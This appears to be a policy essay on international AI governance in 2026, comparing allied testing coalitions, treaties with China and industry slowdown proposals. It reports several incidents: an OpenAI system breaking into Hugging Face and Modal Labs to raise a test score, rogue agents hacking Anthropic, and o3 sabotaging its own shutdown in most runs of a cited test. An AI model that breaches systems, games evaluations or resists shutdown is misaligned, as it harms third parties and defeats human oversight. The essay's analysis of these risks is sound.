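A government can have good reasons to see a dangerous model before its allies do. It may need to decide whether the model is safe to share, and it has direct authority over the company that developed it. The harm depends on how long the allies have to wait. If American review lasts until the release date, British testers can no longer find a weakness before the public gets the model.

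The administration dropped the request within weeks. American developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

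Allies can also work with each other. In May 2026, before the ban, the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information about frontier AI, work together on evaluation methods and exchange staff. They were particularly concerned about cyberattacks and cyber defense, according to Digital Watch's *United Kingdom and Australia tighten alliance on AI security risks*. This is a small version of the cooperation Zelikow and his coauthors wanted to expand, and it doesn't need Washington's permission. But neither government can give the other a model that an American company has withheld from both.

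### Rasser's proposal for a review agency

Rasser, a technology policy analyst, attributes the June episode to the lack of a trusted process for checking a security claim and choosing a proportionate response. The government had used export control law, but it is unclear whether a foreigner who sends requests to a model on an American server receives an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on June 23.

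Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency and emergency powers designed for AI. The same process would apply to every developer whose model raised comparable concerns. He answers the objection that industry or politicians would capture such an agency by arguing that the existing system is already open to capture. In June, one company's unpublished claims about a rival's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He therefore calls for safeguards against capture and enough money for the agency to do its own work.

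The proposal includes a path toward mutual recognition with allies, an arrangement in which one country accepts another's assessment instead of repeating it. British testers could examine one set of AI risks and Americans another, and both governments could use the results. This would save scarce expertise and give Washington a practical reason to keep Britain's AISI involved. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

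Britain cannot assess a model it has not received, and mutual recognition would not by itself guarantee access. An agreement would have to specify when allied testers get a model and what happens to their access in an emergency. Rasser's plan also differs from the 2024 report's, which keeps evaluators separate from regulators. A government could reconcile the two by letting the evaluators report to a separate office that holds the emergency powers.

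### Does the ban refute the case for a coalition?

The ban and the September request are evidence against relying on goodwill. Zelikow and his coauthors based their plan on a memorandum of understanding and the belief that shared interests would hold the allies together. In the interview, Zelikow warned that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation might lead it to discard useful work with partners. In 2026, the administration instead shut partners out because it took the security risks seriously. The report has no provision for that, such as a duty to consult allies or an exemption for their testers.

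The same events support the claim that the United States needs foreigners. An order aimed at foreigners also cut Americans off from two leading models. Helen Toner of Georgetown University called the approach untenable in the long run because American AI companies employ so many foreign nationals. Barring those employees from a model, she said, essentially stops the company's research and development.

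The U.S. government also reversed its exclusion of allies after 18 days in June and again within weeks in the autumn, whereas the nuclear break with Britain lasted twelve years. The quick reversals suggest that Washington saw drawbacks in excluding allies, but it made both at its own discretion and could exclude them again.

A coalition is still needed, but allies have good reason to ask for firmer terms than the report offers. Some are able to bargain. Britain has its testers, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea provide parts of the chip supply chain that American companies cannot easily replace. Allies could negotiate guaranteed access for their testers as part of any new agreement on chip controls, since Washington needs their cooperation to make such controls work. That would be more useful than threatening to cut off chip supplies over a delayed model test, which would be crude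 and would also hurt the suppliers.

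## Why a coalition rather than a global treaty or a pause?

A coalition can start work without China's consent, but it does not limit what China builds, which a treaty might do. Zelikow and colleagues considered a treaty in 2024 and decided that past arms control was "not a very good template" for AI, though they found its history instructive.

### Five objections to arms control

They pointed out that companies, not governments, control the technology. American and Soviet negotiators bargained over missiles their governments owned, but a president who promised to limit AI training would be making promises on behalf of private firms. This makes a treaty harder to reach but doesn't rule one out. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to pass laws that cover private chemical plants, and international inspectors visit some of those plants.

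Governments also hadn't seriously evaluated how adversaries could threaten them with advanced AI. Negotiators who don't know which abilities are dangerous can't decide what to limit or what they can safely give up. In 2024 this was a good reason to assess the threats before negotiating. It is a weaker reason now, at least for hacking, because government testers can describe what the best models do.

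Zelikow and his coauthors thought it was too early to copy the nuclear system's formal division between "haves" and "have nots". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers and requires its other members to forgo the bomb. In AI, the supposed haves hadn't yet worked out their own principles and institutions. They still hadn't done so by June 2026, when Washington's ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models treated Britain the same as China.

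The remaining two objections are historical. The authors say universal controls have a bad record, and cite the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as discouraging precedents. They also say the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach even their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and reached it only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

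### How well does the history support them?

The record on chemical weapons is better than "discouraging". In July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons. By then, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors had verified the destruction.

The Chemical Weapons Convention didn't stop governments that hid weapons or made new ones. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, yet international investigators concluded that its government used sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile that September. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian operatives used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

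How well a treaty on AI would work depends on how much a cheater could do in secret. Anyone who hides one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as they like, so a treaty would struggle to remove models that already exist. Training a new frontier model is much harder to hide because it takes a large data center with a large power supply. The biological weapons treaty is a worse precedent because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after signing it. Its failure is more an argument for inspections than against treaties.

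The figure of eighteen years is right if the count starts with Hiroshima. But the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and in 1959 it and the United States both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allows inspections there. The underlying point, that verification has to be practical for both sides, holds up better. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors might also be spies. The treaty that followed left out underground tests.

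Daley expects similar trouble with AI, because each extra measure of assurance may reveal something valuable to a rival. An agreement to declare large training runs in advance would require less of both sides than a cap on capabilities. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to agree even to that.

### Would a ban on research be futile?

Asked in his Hoover Institution interview how to stay on guard without stifling innovation, Zelikow said that banning AI research "would probably be futile". He didn't explain this at length, but he had said earlier in the interview that knowledge about frontier AI spreads very fast, which is likely his reason.

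Zelikow compares AI to nuclear fission, and the early history of fission gives him some support. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on chain reactions, but a French group published anyway. Governments later had more success controlling nuclear materials than nuclear ideas. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five might have them within about a decade.

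Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of enriched uranium. Recent proposals for a pause rely heavily on limiting large training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips. Zelikow's argument is strong against a ban on ideas but much weaker against a limit on computing power. The argument against such a limit would grow stronger over time, though, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

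### The restrictions they accept

Zelikow and colleagues do accept some limits, including a presumption against publishing frontier weights without independent evaluation. The evaluators would use the same elicitation methods as in the defensive work. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and learn who is behind it, but it can no longer do either once it publishes the weights. Users may also improve a published model with techniques that didn't exist when it was tested. Open weights save rival governments time and money, which weakens American limits on chip exports.

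Zelikow and his coauthors expect these limits to slow, but not prevent, the spread of dangerous abilities. Spies can steal a company's secret weights, and other governments and criminal networks will probably get some of what they want. An American rule also wouldn't bind foreign developers. Hunyuan-Large, the open model the paper cites as a warning against complacency, came from China.

They conclude that if governments can't contain the spread, they need countermeasures even more. This is right but incomplete, because restriction and defense also depend on each other. Holding back a model for six months does little good unless defenders use the time to fix software or prepare for an outbreak. Where defenses take years to build, as they often do in biology, delay is more useful, and the case for strict limits is stronger than the authors make it.

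Zelikow and his co-authors are vaguer about emergencies, and don't say what belongs in their "playbook of options" for self-improving AI. Some tools they discuss elsewhere could go into it. The president could use the Defense Production Act to pool or redirect companies' computing power, and chipmakers might one day build limits on misuse into the hardware. They also write that better-informed governments may choose to constrain who can create more advanced AI or to oversee the training of new models. So they never ruled out a pause, but they objected to settling on one before governments could judge the danger for themselves.

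### The case for a deal with China

Ferguson (2026), another historian at the Hoover Institution, makes one of the strongest arguments for a treaty. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China is behind in chips and models, and has reason to fear an American cyberattack that uses a model like Anthropic's Mythos. It might therefore act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

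Ferguson answers the point about eighteen years by arguing that the Soviets wouldn't discuss limits on their arsenal until they had caught up, whereas China needs limits now because it is behind and vulnerable. He wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos. He also wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He doesn't explain how anyone would check compliance, and a regime run by two privileged powers would create the division between haves and have-nots that Zelikow and his coauthors wanted to avoid.

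The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* covers compliance in far more detail. The nonprofit published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, which it calls Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, told Lawfare that superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper.

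Under Plan A, all new AI research and training would take place in data centers open to inspectors from several countries, who would make sure that operators logged and published what they did. Other data centers would only answer customers' requests, which would stay private. Engineers would limit the connections between chips in these centers, making training very inefficient. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize an interview with Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. A secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

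Plan A also includes a precaution in case the deal fails. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast. If the deal failed after years of building data centers, the race would resume faster than before. The plan therefore makes the new data centers easy to destroy, so that each country would be left with roughly the computing power it had at the start.

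A deal with China looks harder to reach politically than technically. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Beijing would most want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept permanent second place and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement.

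*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes going further by halting dangerous advances until development could continue safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and cap the computation used in a training run. Members would track AI chips to verify the caps, and people could keep using today's safe applications. The research limits would be the hardest to enforce, since a small team can test a new idea without a giant data center.

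### The case against any deal

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree with Ferguson that China wants limits because it is behind, and they see that as the reason to refuse them. They expect that American companies would obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own companies cheat. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They would rather deny China chips, tools and expertise, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

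Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors could never verify an agreement, because the same model can do legal work and write fraudulent emails with no visible change. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) This is a good objection to rules about how people use a model, but a much weaker one to Plan A, whose inspectors would watch training. They also cite chip smuggling as a sign that a treaty would fail, but their own strategy depends on the same controls that smugglers evade.

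| | Coalition defense | Treaty to slow AI (Plan A) | Pause (2025 draft treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Allies and companies that join | The US and China, then other countries with major AI programs or chip suppliers | Members of a coalition led by the US and China |
| What it needs from China | Nothing | Open training centers and published research | Limits on training and dangerous research |
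| How others check compliance | Agreements among partners, and intelligence on rivals | Inspectors and public logs | Chip tracking |
| If a rival defects | Allies rely on defenses they have already built | Countries destroy the new data centers | Members must stop the defector or lose the benefit of the pause |
| Loss of control | Evaluation and unspecified emergency options | Slower, public development | A halt until work can continue safely |

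### What if the danger is built at home?

Kokotajlo ranks loss of control first among the five problems that Plan A addresses, and terrorists with biological weapons last. Zelikow and his coauthors focused mostly on hostile use. If Kokotajlo's ranking is right, a defense against enemies misses the main danger. Such a defense could also make that danger worse, because a coalition formed to secure "democratic advantage" gives its members a reason to keep their own companies ahead.

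Incidents in the summer of 2026 made this objection more concrete, and none of them required a foreign enemy. An OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training after hacks by rogue agents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

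The best reply is that much defensive work helps no matter who the attacker is. A software fix that stops a foreign hacker's AI agent also stops an escaped agent looking for the same flaw. Evaluators with access to the strongest models would be well placed to notice one that resists control, and a treaty would need people like them to judge when development could safely resume. AI companies sped up the race after 2024 mainly with private money and for their own reasons.

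Coalition defense works for models that defenders can still keep up with. It is much less reassuring against a system that finds new weaknesses faster than people can repair them, and the coalition's evaluators could only warn a company that was about to build one. Coalition defense therefore needs a rule for when development should stop and someone with the power to enforce it. Faster development lacks both too. Dodge and Hochberg recommend going as quickly as possible, even though they cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

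### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay or its direction, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

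In 2024, the fact that companies held the capabilities was a reason to doubt that governments could deliver restraint. That objection was weaker by September 2026, because the companies' own leaders were asking for restraint and a handful of firms is easier to coordinate than a scattered industry. But they had promised very little that anyone could enforce. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, the profit motive and pushback from Trump among the obstacles. Executives from Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies later promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described voluntary steps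 by Anthropic and proposed principles for legislation.

Amodei also accepted that China limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slowed down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. In August, Kokotajlo put that lead at about six months. So a pause without China could be useful, but it would be short.

Zelikow and his coauthors argued that arms control works only when opponents have some understanding of each other's strategic needs, and events in 2026 have given them little reason to change their minds. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, but Ferguson doubted that the summit did much to reassure Xi. Berkowitz saw no similar change in attitude in China in September, and in October Salib was still asking how to bring Beijing into a deal.

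The September statements also left open, as Berkowitz noted, whether the companies agreed on what "slow" and oversight meant. Someone would then have to judge whether the companies had kept their word, and Zelikow and colleagues had warned that "companies should not grade their own homework". The public testers they wanted for defense could do this, but only if governments made the testers' findings binding enough to hold a company back.
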